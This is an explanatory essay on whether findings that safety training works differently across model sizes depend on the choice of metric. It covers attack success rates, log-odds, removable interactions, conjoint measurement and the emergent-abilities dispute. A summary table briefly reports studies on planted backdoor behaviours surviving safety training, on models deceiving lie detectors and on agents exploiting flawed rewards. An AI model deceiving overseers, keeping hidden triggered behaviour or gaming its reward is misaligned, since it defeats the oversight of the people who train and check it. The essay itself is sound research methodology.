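# Do Claims That Safety Training Works Differently in Larger Models Depend on the Metric?

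## What it means to say that safety training works differently in larger models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. That alone does not produce an assistant that refuses to help with a crime, so developers add safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, tell the truth or resist flattery.

The best-known form of that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learned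 to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

Safety training methods have since multiplied. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three of them on open models of eight to nine billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. The choice of method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. "Safety training" therefore covers several procedures, and a comparison across model sizes means little unless every model is trained with the same one.

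Model size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Bai and colleagues worked with seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion, each roughly four times the one before. Size is only a rough guide to ability, because how much each parameter contributes depends on how much data the developer trained the model on (Canale, 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*). *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many released models, found that refusal behaviour varies less within a model family, even across generations and sizes, than between families. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another therefore mostly shows how the developers differ.

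### The usual metrics

A metric is a number used to score a behaviour. The usual metric for resistance to misuse is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful output, but the same name is used for other quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published rates often give the share of harmful requests for which at least one of many attempts worked. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 works about 98% of the time. The paper takes the number 392 from a published comparison between one attack's best-of-392 rate and another's single-attempt rate.

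A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing everything, so careful studies report both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match a view the user has stated. When there are two possible answers, a model that ignores the user's view would still match it about half the time.

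Because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, researchers often convert them to log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0 for a rate of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. An increase from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, while an increase from 89% to 99% raises them by 2.5, although both are ten percentage points.

Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' reward-model scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second. If the difference is Δ, the probability of that preference is 1/(1 + e^−Δ). When two replies have equal scores, adding one point to one of them raises its win rate from 50% to 73%, and a second point raises it to 88%. Bai and colleagues treat win rates, reward scores and Elo ratings (the system chess players use) as interchangeable, with one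 point of reward worth about 174 Elo points.

The spacing of those scores comes partly from an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model by assuming that score differences follow a logistic distribution. Under a different distribution, the same human choices would yield differently spaced scores. This hardly matters for the scores' usual purpose, which is picking the better reply. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used only to find the best reply needs to be right only up to a monotone transformation, which keeps scores in the same order but may change the distances between them. (Monotone here always means strictly monotone, so unequal scores stay unequal.) Comparing how much two models improved, however, requires the distances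 as well as the order.

Researchers switch between these metrics, sometimes within one paper. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) plots attack success on a linear axis to compare model sizes, on a logarithmic axis to show the effect of varying the attacker's computing power, and on a log-odds axis to follow a model through adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the attacked examples. Each choice of axis makes some trend easier to read, but it also determines which improvements count as equal.

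### A difference between differences

In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed 60% of the time against a small model and 20% of the time against a large one before safety training. After the same training, the rates are 30% and 6%. The attacks and the scoring method do not change.

In these numbers, attack success falls with model size, from 60% to 20% among the untrained models and from 30% to 6% among the trained ones. That is a claim about size and does not involve the effect of training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tested a claim of this kind on models that developers had already finished. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

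Another claim is that training lowers attack success, from 60% to 30% in one model and from 20% to 6% in the other. This kind of claim can be tested at a single model size. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) followed one 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning and found that two forms of sycophancy rose while another showed no clear trend. Those results describe the effect of training but can't show whether it depends on size.

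Both claims depend only on which of two scores is higher, so rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change them. If all four rates are converted to logarithms or log-odds, 60% is still above 30% and 20% is still above 6%. The same is true of a finding in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which increased the amount of safety training from 256 examples to 2,048. At every amount, models trained only on written reasons for refusing had a lower over-refusal rate than models trained on refusal statements or on both.

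"Safety training works differently in larger models" is another sort of statement. It says that the effect of training at one size is not equal to its effect at another. Statisticians call this an interaction, and psychology students, as Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, recall, learn to spot one on a graph because "the lines are not parallel." Written out for the invented case, with m for whatever metric the researcher has chosen, the interaction is

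[m(60%) − m(30%)] − [m(20%) − m(6%)].

A result of zero means that training helped both models equally, and a positive result means that it helped the small model more. The formula subtracts one distance from another, so its value, and possibly its sign, depends on how m spaces the scores.

| How the gain is counted | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of attack success | 60 → 30: 30 points | 20 → 6: 14 points | Small |
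| Share of successful attacks removed | 50% | 70% | Large |
| Growth in the share of attacks resisted | 40% → 70%: up 75% | 80% → 94%: up 17.5% | Small |
| Log-odds of attack success | 1.25 | 1.37 | Nearly equal |
| Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds | 99.99% → 97.2%: 2.8 points | 89.3% → 46.1%: 43 points | Large |

The result in the proportional rows depends on which outcome we count. In relative terms, the large model gains more if we count the attacks that succeed, but the small model gains more if we count the attacks that fail, even though both counts carry exactly the same information. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping successes for failures only flips the sign. This makes log-odds convenient, but it doesn't prove that they are the right metric.

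The last row assumes that every request is equally easy to attack and that attempts are independent, which makes the ten-attempt rate another monotone transformation of the single-attempt rate. Real requests vary in how easy they are to attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies under many settings, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased. With real prompts, then, moving from one attempt to many can change what is being measured and possibly the order of the models, which is a worse problem than uneven spacing.

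Statistical testing does not resolve the disagreement between metrics. Suppose each of the four rates comes from 500 independent attempts. In percentage points, the interaction is 16 (standard error about 3.7), so a researcher would report that training does significantly more for the small model. If the researcher instead used the logarithm of the rates to test proportional cuts, the interaction would be −0.51 (standard error about 0.21), a significant advantage for the large model. In log-odds, it is −0.11 (standard error about 0.26), which is no detectable interaction. More data would shrink the standard errors, but the first two results would still disagree.

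Wagenmakers and colleagues give an everyday example. A driver with 100 km to cover can speed up from 40 to 50 km/h or from 60 to 70 km/h. Both changes add 10 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. Trip time is a re-expression of speed with the order reversed, yet effects that are equal in speed are unequal in trip time.

Researchers who study safety training often don't know which scale matters. If the aim is to count harmful outputs per hundred attacks, percentage points are the natural unit, and it is true that training leads to 30 fewer harmful outputs in the small model and 14 fewer in the large one. But "safety training works less well on large models" is a claim about something unobserved, such as the strength of a model's disposition to refuse, which psychologists would call a latent variable. Nobody knows how that disposition maps onto a percentage. Wagenmakers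 and colleagues describe the same problem in memory research, where a true statement about the proportion of words recalled becomes a doubtful one about memory. They call an interaction removable if some monotone transformation of the metric makes the effects equal.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid estimate. For an interaction, four rates must meet these conditions. In one of their worked cases, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. If a judge's errors vary with model size or with training, they can produce an apparent interaction where none exists, and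 changing the metric will not correct it.

### What researchers have reported

The table summarizes Canale's survey of published findings on how each risk changes with model size. Most of the comparisons in the survey cover two to five sizes within one model family. Most also date from before 2025 and involve models that developers have since replaced.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
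|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards | Attacks built from many examples need fewer of them | RLHF models harder to attack, 2.7B–52B; adversarial training needs fewer examples | No correlation within families, 7B–70B |
| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, 1.5B–72B | None listed | Safeguards fragile, no size trend reported |
| Sycophancy | More agreement with the user, up to 540B; with images, 72.4% → 95.3% from 7B to 72B | Reliance on language shortcuts, 27.5% → 4.7% in the same image models | Common across assistants |
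| Truthfulness | Largest pretrained models least truthful | Confidence better matched to accuracy | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception and hidden behaviour | Planted behaviours outlast safety training most in the largest models | Deception that a lie detector misses, 34% → 14% from 1B to 405B | None listed |
| Exploiting a flawed reward | More capable agents do it more often | 6.9B model over-optimises less than a 1B one | Weak dependence on size |
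| Capability lost to safety training | None listed | A loss below about 10B, a gain at 13B and 52B | One task with a loss at every size |

Nearly every row contains conflicting results, and even a single entry can combine results that conflict. For the poisoning entry, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models learn harmful behaviour from corrupted training data faster on average, but that the Gemma-2 family probably shows the reverse.

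Canale attributes this to the studies measuring different quantities, and argues that "alignment" is not one property that gets easier or harder as models grow. This seems right, though incomplete. The survey counts a trend as worse if either the risk or the effort needed to contain it grows, but one can grow while the other shrinks. For example, larger models might flatter more before training and still need fewer examples to stop. Canale's own experiments measure the effort directly.

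But the table also mixes the kinds of claim that the invented case keeps separate. The claim that larger pretrained models are less truthful is about size, and only some entries concern an interaction between size and safety training. For example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while three other types of model showed no trend with size. The shift from capability loss to capability gain and the persistence of planted behaviours in the largest models are also interactions. Bai and colleagues report another, which the survey leaves out. They found that RLHF improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and that the effect "increases with model size".

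Each of these findings rests on scores in one metric, such as a percentage, a rating or a reward score, and the researchers could have chosen another. Which findings depend only on the order of the scores, and which also depend on the size of the gaps between them?

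## Mathematical results: which interactions survive every change of metric

Memory researchers had identified this problem by 1978. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall falls with time in both, but further in one. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored information, which nobody can observe, relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four rising curves that might describe this relationship. With two of them, the information declines faster in the condition where recall falls further. The third makes the declines equal, and the fourth makes the information decline more slowly in that condition.

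Two simpler conclusions, that recall is better in one condition and that it falls with time, hold for all four curves. Loftus concluded that crossover interactions, in which the order of the scores on one factor depends on the level of the other, also survive every change of metric. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions nonremovable, because no monotone transformation can make effects equal when they run in opposite directions. They also separate out a borderline class, which Loftus had counted with the crossovers. A borderline interaction is nonremovable only if an effect at one level is exactly zero. All other interactions are removable.

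### Two sizes, with and without training

Loftus left out the proofs, but the two-by-two case takes only a few lines. Let a and b be the attack success rates of a small model before and after training, and let c and d be those of a large model. Training has equal effects on a metric m when

m(a) − m(b) = m(c) − m(d).

Moving two terms across gives

m(a) − m(c) = m(b) − m(d),

which means that size makes the same difference before training as after it. A metric that equalises the effects of training therefore equalises the effects of size as well.

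An interaction is therefore removable exactly when training changes attack success in the same direction at both sizes and size changes it in the same direction with and without training. Both conditions are necessary because a monotone transformation keeps the sign of every comparison. If training lowers attack success in one model and raises it in the other, the two sides of the first equation have opposite signs in every metric. If training changes attack success in only one model, one side is zero and the other isn't. The same argument applies to size and the second equation.

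To see that the conditions are sufficient, suppose that training and larger size both lower attack success. Then a is the highest of the four rates, d is the lowest, and b and c lie between them. If the metric m assigns the rates the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, from highest to lowest, then m(a) + m(d) and m(b) + m(c) both equal 3, which is the first equation rearranged. If b and c are tied, the values 2, 1, 1 and 0 work. Straight lines between the four points complete the metric. If either factor works in the other direction, swapping the labels of its two levels gives the same case.

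The invented rates of 60%, 30%, 20% and 6% meet both conditions, so their interaction is removable. Some metrics also reverse it, as switching from percentage points to proportional cuts did. A finding of no interaction, shown by parallel lines, depends on the metric just as much. Loftus noted that such a finding is uninterpretable when both factors have an effect.

A researcher has to check two plots because there are two conditions. Suppose training cuts attack success from 40% to 30% in a small model and from 60% to 10% in a large one. With size on the horizontal axis and a line for each training condition, the lines spread apart without crossing, and the interaction looks removable. But the lines cross when training is on the horizontal axis and each model has its own line, because the large model is easier to attack before training and harder to attack afterwards. No metric can equalise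 these effects, because the range from 60% to 10% contains the whole range from 40% to 30% and so stays longer however one stretches the axis.

When training helps at both sizes, the claim that "training does more in larger models" survives every change of metric only if the large model starts out worse than the small one and ends up better.

Ties are harder to use. Suppose attacks succeed 70% of the time on an untrained small model and 30% of the time on an untrained large one. After training, all 500 attempts on each model fail. If the two trained models are truly equal, training helped the small model more on every metric. But 500 failures are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. If the true rates are 0.5% for the small model and 0.01% for the large one, the log-odds of a successful attack fell more for the large model (8.4) than for the small one (6.1).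 A nonsignificant difference at 0% or 100% is weak evidence of equality, because small differences are hard to detect there. Wagenmakers and colleagues introduced the borderline class partly to stop researchers from claiming a nonremovable interaction by including a condition that is too hard or too easy.

### A shortcut, and how often researchers need it

The direction checks can be done with three sums. Write p = a − b for the training effect in the small model and q = c − d for the effect in the large one. The interaction is p − q, and the main effect of training, added over the two sizes, is p + q. Since

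(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq,

the interaction is smaller in absolute value than the main effect of training exactly when p and q have the same sign. The same algebra works for size. An interaction is therefore removable exactly when it is smaller than both main effects, borderline when it equals the smaller one, and nonremovable when it exceeds the smaller one.

For 60%, 30%, 20% and 6%, the interaction is 16 points. It is removable because it is smaller than both main effects, which are 44 points for training and 64 for size. In the example with crossing lines, the interaction is 40 points and the main effects are 60 and 0, so it is not removable. All these numbers would change on another metric, but the classification would not, because it depends only on the signs of the differences between pairs of rates.

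Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, state this rule and conclude more broadly that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable, even when it is a main effect. The smallest has to be identified from the raw effects, because p-values and standardised effect sizes can rank them differently. In the crossing example, attack success averaged over the two training conditions is 35% at both sizes. In log-odds the large model looks safer on average (−0.90 against −0.63), while squaring the rates makes it look less safe. The interaction in this example holds under every metric, but which model is safer on average depends on the metric.

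Four unequal scores can be ranked in 24 orders. Geoffrey Iverson, who proved the rule in an addendum to that paper, divides these orders into three groups of eight: those in which both factors keep their direction, those in which only one does, and those in which neither does. A change of metric can remove the interaction only in the first group, so one might expect most published interactions to survive every change of metric.

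Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found that only 4 were nonremovable, meaning that they survive every change of metric. Another 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. For almost half of the 66, the articles gave too few statistics for a firm classification, so they had to judge from the plots. A likely reason for the low count is that researchers choose factors whose direction of effect they already know, such as age or delay. Safety training is also such a factor, because it is meant to lower attack success at every model size. If it does, the interaction can be nonremovable only if training changes how the sizes rank on attack success.

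Few researchers seem to check whether an interaction is removable. The same team showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, plotted results with a conclusion about an underlying process such as long-term memory. Only 4 recognised that the interaction was removable. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned that an interaction can be removable.

Even an undisputed metric doesn't fully solve the problem. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who sign up for a 5 km race either early or late, and who run either alone or with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, so the four groups train 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week. Their race times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. A friend saves the late registrants 5 minutes and the early ones only 1. Minutes are a valid measure of race time, and the interaction in minutes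 is real, but the two causes have additive effects on the number of training runs. An exact count of harmful outputs could likewise show an interaction between causes whose effects on some underlying quantity are additive.

Experimenters can design a study so that its result is more likely to hold on every metric. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe matching, which adjusts the task until the groups start from the same score. For language models, a researcher could tune the strength of the attacks until half of them succeed against each model before safety training. If the starting rates really are equal, the model with the lower attack success rate after training has improved more on every metric. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest choosing materials that make the lines cross, so that the group that starts behind finishes ahead. A researcher could look for a set of attacks on which the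 large model starts out clearly worse, and confirm the starting rates with fresh attempts before training. The result might not hold for other attacks.

### More sizes and more doses

Most studies of model size use more than two sizes. With two training conditions, any number of sizes and no tied scores, an interaction is still removable as long as training changes scores in the same direction at every size and the sizes rank in the same order before and after training.

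The proof comes from graph theory. Each model's scores before and after training are the two ends of an interval, and training has equal effects when all the intervals have the same length. If the directions are consistent, no interval contains another, because a model that starts higher also ends higher. Bogart and West (1997), in *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"*, show that such intervals can always be made the same length without changing the order of their ends. They start with the lowest interval and stretch or shrink it to length 1. The next interval may overlap the first but extends above it, so they can bring it to length 1 by adjusting only the part above the first, which leaves the first unchanged. This is always possible because the overlap is shorter than 1. They then repeat the step for each remaining interval.

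Suppose training lowers attack success from 80% to 35% in a small model, from 50% to 20% in a medium one and from 25% to 10% in a large one. The reductions are 45, 30 and 15 points, which looks like a strong trend. A metric that assigns the rates 10%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 80% the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.25 keeps them in the same order, but on that metric every model improves by exactly 1.

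Adding model sizes therefore gives more pairs in which a reversal might appear, but no new kind of test. Garcia-Marques and colleagues recommend extra levels for a different reason. If the scores for two groups form straight lines with different slopes across four levels, a simple curved metric is unlikely to explain the interaction. This argument rests only on plausibility, because some metric still removes the interaction as long as the directions stay consistent.

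When both factors have at least three levels, a new test called double cancellation becomes available. It comes from conjoint measurement, a theory Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964 to establish when two factors' effects can be added. Loftus gives a short account of the test. The table applies it to three model sizes and three doses of safety training. The percentages are invented refusal rates on harmful requests, and the numbers in brackets are values on another metric.

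| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% (0) | 30% (2) | 50% (6) |
| Medium | 35% (3) | 45% (5) | 65% (9) |
| Large | 55% (8) | 75% (10) | 90% (14) |

The first increase in dose raises the three models' refusal rates by 20, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the second raises them by 20, 20 and 15. The interaction is removable because the bracketed values keep the order of all nine rates, and on that metric the first increase adds 2 at every model size and the second adds 4.

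If one cell changes so that the small model refuses 62% of requests after 10,000 examples, refusal still rises with dose at every size and with size at every dose, but no metric can remove the interaction any more. A metric that removed it would make the effects of size and dose simply add. On that metric, going from medium to large would have a larger effect than going from 1,000 examples to 10,000, because the large model with 1,000 examples refuses more than the medium model with 10,000 (75% against 65%). Going from small to medium would also have a larger effect than going from 100 examples to 1,000, because the medium model with 100 examples refuses more than the small model with 1,000 (35% against 30%). Both steps in size together would then outweigh both steps in dose, so the large model with 100 examples would have to refuse more than the small model with 10,000, but it refuses less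 (55% against 62%).

In general, write f for the contribution of size and g for the contribution of dose. Double cancellation requires that if

f(large) + g(1,000) > f(medium) + g(10,000) and
f(medium) + g(100) > f(small) + g(1,000),

then

f(large) + g(100) > f(small) + g(10,000).

Adding the two premises and cancelling f(medium) and g(1,000) gives the conclusion, which is how the rule got its name. The rule must also hold with all three inequalities reversed.

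A failure of this kind establishes less than a reversal does. In the altered table, any two of the three models pass the direction checks, so some metric equalises the effects of dose for that pair. The data rule out equal effects at all three sizes, but they don't show at which size training works better. Such data are also hard to collect, because three comparisons must all be reliable. With 500 requests in each cell, the difference between 35% and 30% is only about 1.7 standard errors.

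Larger tables need one test for each choice of three sizes and three doses, which comes to 140 tests for seven sizes and four doses. A single failure rules out an additive metric, but a large table can pass every test and still have no such metric. A simpler method is to search directly for values of f and g that reproduce the observed order, which means solving a set of linear inequalities with standard software.

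### What partial knowledge of the metric adds

These results assume that we know only that the metric preserves order. Loftus also worked out what follows if the rate is a concave function of the underlying variable, rising steeply at first and then flattening. In that case, each further point of refusal requires a larger change in the underlying disposition than the point before it.

If training raises refusal from 20% to 30% in a small model and from 50% to 75% in a large one, and the curve relating disposition to refusal rate is concave, the large model's disposition must have moved further. It gained more points, and each point requires a larger change in disposition at higher refusal rates. The same conclusion holds when the gains are equal, such as from 20% to 30% and from 50% to 60%. But if the small model goes from 20% to 50% and the large one from 60% to 75%, the small model gained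 more points while each required a smaller change, so either model's disposition could have moved further. With a concave curve, then, the interaction is uninterpretable only when the model with the higher refusal rates gains fewer points. With a curve that starts flat and steepens, it is uninterpretable only when that model gains more points. A straight line makes every interaction interpretable.

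Knowing only that a curve is S-shaped does not help, because such a curve steepens in one part and flattens in another. This matters for safety training because the usual models of percentages, including log-odds, use S-shaped curves. Knowing where the curve changes from steepening to flattening would help if all four rates were on the same side of that point, but in the log-odds model its location at 50% is an assumption.

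If the curve is fully specified, a researcher can convert the scores to the underlying variable and analyse that instead. Wagenmakers and colleagues do this for reaction times with the diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. On their curve, a slowdown from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the quality of the evidence than one from 600 to 650. None of these times is near a floor or a ceiling, so avoiding extreme scores is not enough to prevent the problem.

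They also answer the objection that researchers should simply pick the proper metric. The quality of evidence in the diffusion model may depend on the firing of neurons, which may in turn depend on chemical changes. Effects that add up at one of these levels may interact at another, and each level is a legitimate thing to study. They also reject the proposal to choose whatever transformation best suits the statistical test, since a convenient metric need not correspond to any psychological process. Both replies apply to refusal, which could be described by a rate, by the probability of the first word of a reply, or by activity inside the network. Without a worked-out model, they recommend trying several plausible transformations or using methods that rely only on order, such as state-trace analysis.

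### Averages over prompts

So far, each transformation has applied to a model's overall score, such as its attack success rate. But that score is usually an average over many prompts, and a researcher could instead transform each prompt's score before averaging. This can change even which of two models scores higher.

Suppose attacks on one model succeed with probability 0.5 on each of two prompts, while attacks on another model succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.12. The averages are 0.50 and 0.51, so the second model looks slightly more vulnerable. The averages of the logarithms are −0.69 and −1.11, so on that metric the second model looks much less vulnerable. The order of the averages reversed even though taking logarithms preserves the order of the individual probabilities.

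Changing the metric cannot reverse the order of two average scores if one set of scores has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. This means that at every threshold, at least as large a share of the dominant set's scores lies above the threshold, and at some threshold a larger share does. With equal numbers of prompts, this is the same as sorting both lists from high to low and finding that every entry in one list is at least as high as the entry beside it, and at least one is higher. A monotone transformation preserves each of those comparisons, so it preserves the order of the averages. If the lists cross, a metric can reverse that order if it is nearly flat except for a steep rise at a threshold where the set with the lower average has the larger share of scores above it. The lists in the example cross because 0.9 is above 0.5 but 0.12 is below it.

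*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) uses invented answers about how often people feel sad to illustrate the problem. Among 100 Marines, 40 answer "never" and 30 answer "always"; among 100 students, 5 answer "never" and 20 answer "always". If the five possible answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the Marines average 2.75 and the students 3.62, so the students appear sadder. If "always" counts as 20 instead of 5, the averages are 7.25 and 6.62, and the Marines appear sadder.

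*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016) points out that two normal distributions with different spreads always cross. If a score X is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(cX) is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). As c grows, the σ term dominates, and the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher average. If that group already had the higher average, the transformation −e^(−cX) gives it the lower one for large enough c. The ranking of two models by average reward could be reversed in the same way if their scores were normally distributed with even slightly different spreads.

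How often this matters depends on which metrics one accepts as plausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. They measured how unevenly a transformation spaces the answers on a scale, from 0 when all the gaps are equal to 1 when there is a single jump, and ran experiments to estimate how unevenly people use such scales. About 60% of the published results change sign under some monotone transformation, but only about 25% do so under a plausible one. The relative sizes of effects were less robust. For example, the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially even under plausible transformations. This is relevant to claims of an interaction because they also compare magnitudes. The 25% figure depends on evidence about how people answer surveys, so finding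 the equivalent figure for an AI judge that rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 would require separate experiments.

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) gives an exact condition for interactions. It studies an economic method that assumes two groups would have changed by equal amounts without a policy. It proves that equal changes in the groups' averages stay equal under every monotone transformation of the individual scores exactly when the share of scores above each threshold also changes equally in both groups. For safety training, the share of replies above any given level of harm would have to fall by the same number of percentage points in both models. The proof compares the original scores with a version that subtracts 1 from every score up to some threshold. Both versions keep the scores in the same order, and their averages differ by the share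 of scores up to that threshold. If the changes in averages are equal on both versions, the changes in that share must therefore be equal too.

If a judge marks each attempt as either a success or a failure, there is just one threshold. Transforming the individual marks then only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so every interaction survives. Binary scoring therefore avoids the averaging problem, but transforming the success rate itself, for example to log-odds, can still remove an interaction.

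With graded scores, transforming the individual scores can remove or reverse an interaction. By the same reasoning, "training does more for the small model" survives every such transformation only if training reduces the share of replies at or above each threshold by at least as much in the small model as in the large one, and by more at one or more thresholds. Suppose a judge rates replies as harmless, partly harmful or fully harmful. In the small model, training lowers the share of replies that are at least partly harmful from 70% to 30%, and the share that are fully harmful from 30% to 20%. In the large model, the first share falls from 50% to 20% and the second from 30% to 10%. If the ratings count as 0, 1 and 2, the average falls by 0.5 in both models, so there is no interaction. If they count as 0, 1 and 4, the large model improves more, by 0.9 against 0.7. If they count as 0, 3 and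 4, the small model improves more, by 1.3 against 1.1.

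## Re-scoring the same models: the dispute over emergent abilities and meaningful units

The best-known dispute about metrics in language-model research concerns abilities, not safety training. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. On a typical plot, the score stays near zero or chance over several model sizes and then rises steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer may get no warning of them.

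Scores jump when they rise more between two neighbouring model sizes than between two smaller ones. Claiming a jump therefore means comparing differences between scores, as claiming an interaction does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

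A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L.

Suppose five successively larger models get each token right, independently, with probability p = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. On a five-token answer, their exact-match accuracies are 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The first increase in size adds less than 5 percentage points and the last adds 26. But the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls by 0.5 each time.

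Schaeffer and colleagues calculate p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token, from the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of p. In their illustration, the loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, so p rises smoothly too. They concede that token errors aren't independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

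Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.25 gets about one in a thousand five-token answers right, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

They tested this account by having four OpenAI GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to correct, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

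They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed by hand. In Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives the options.

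Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. When small networks reconstructed images, their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

These results show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump was created this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

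### Replies and later evidence

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replied that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed to jumps that remain under softer scoring. For example, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink when models transliterate words into the phonetic alphabet. On some other tasks, performance falls over several model sizes before it rises, and no monotone transformation of the score can remove that reversal.

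Wei thought a smooth metric would be most valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but had seen little evidence that any could. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that prediction is difficult partly because multiple-choice accuracy depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the right one. A model that gives 40% to the right option and 50% to a wrong one answers incorrectly, while a model that gives 30% to the right option and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones answers correctly. The first model gives the right option more probability but scores lower on accuracy, so neither measure is a monotone transformation of the other.

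Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text, instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On four harder datasets of exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

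On the two exam datasets, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. A model that gives 100% to a random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly even when there is a real threshold.

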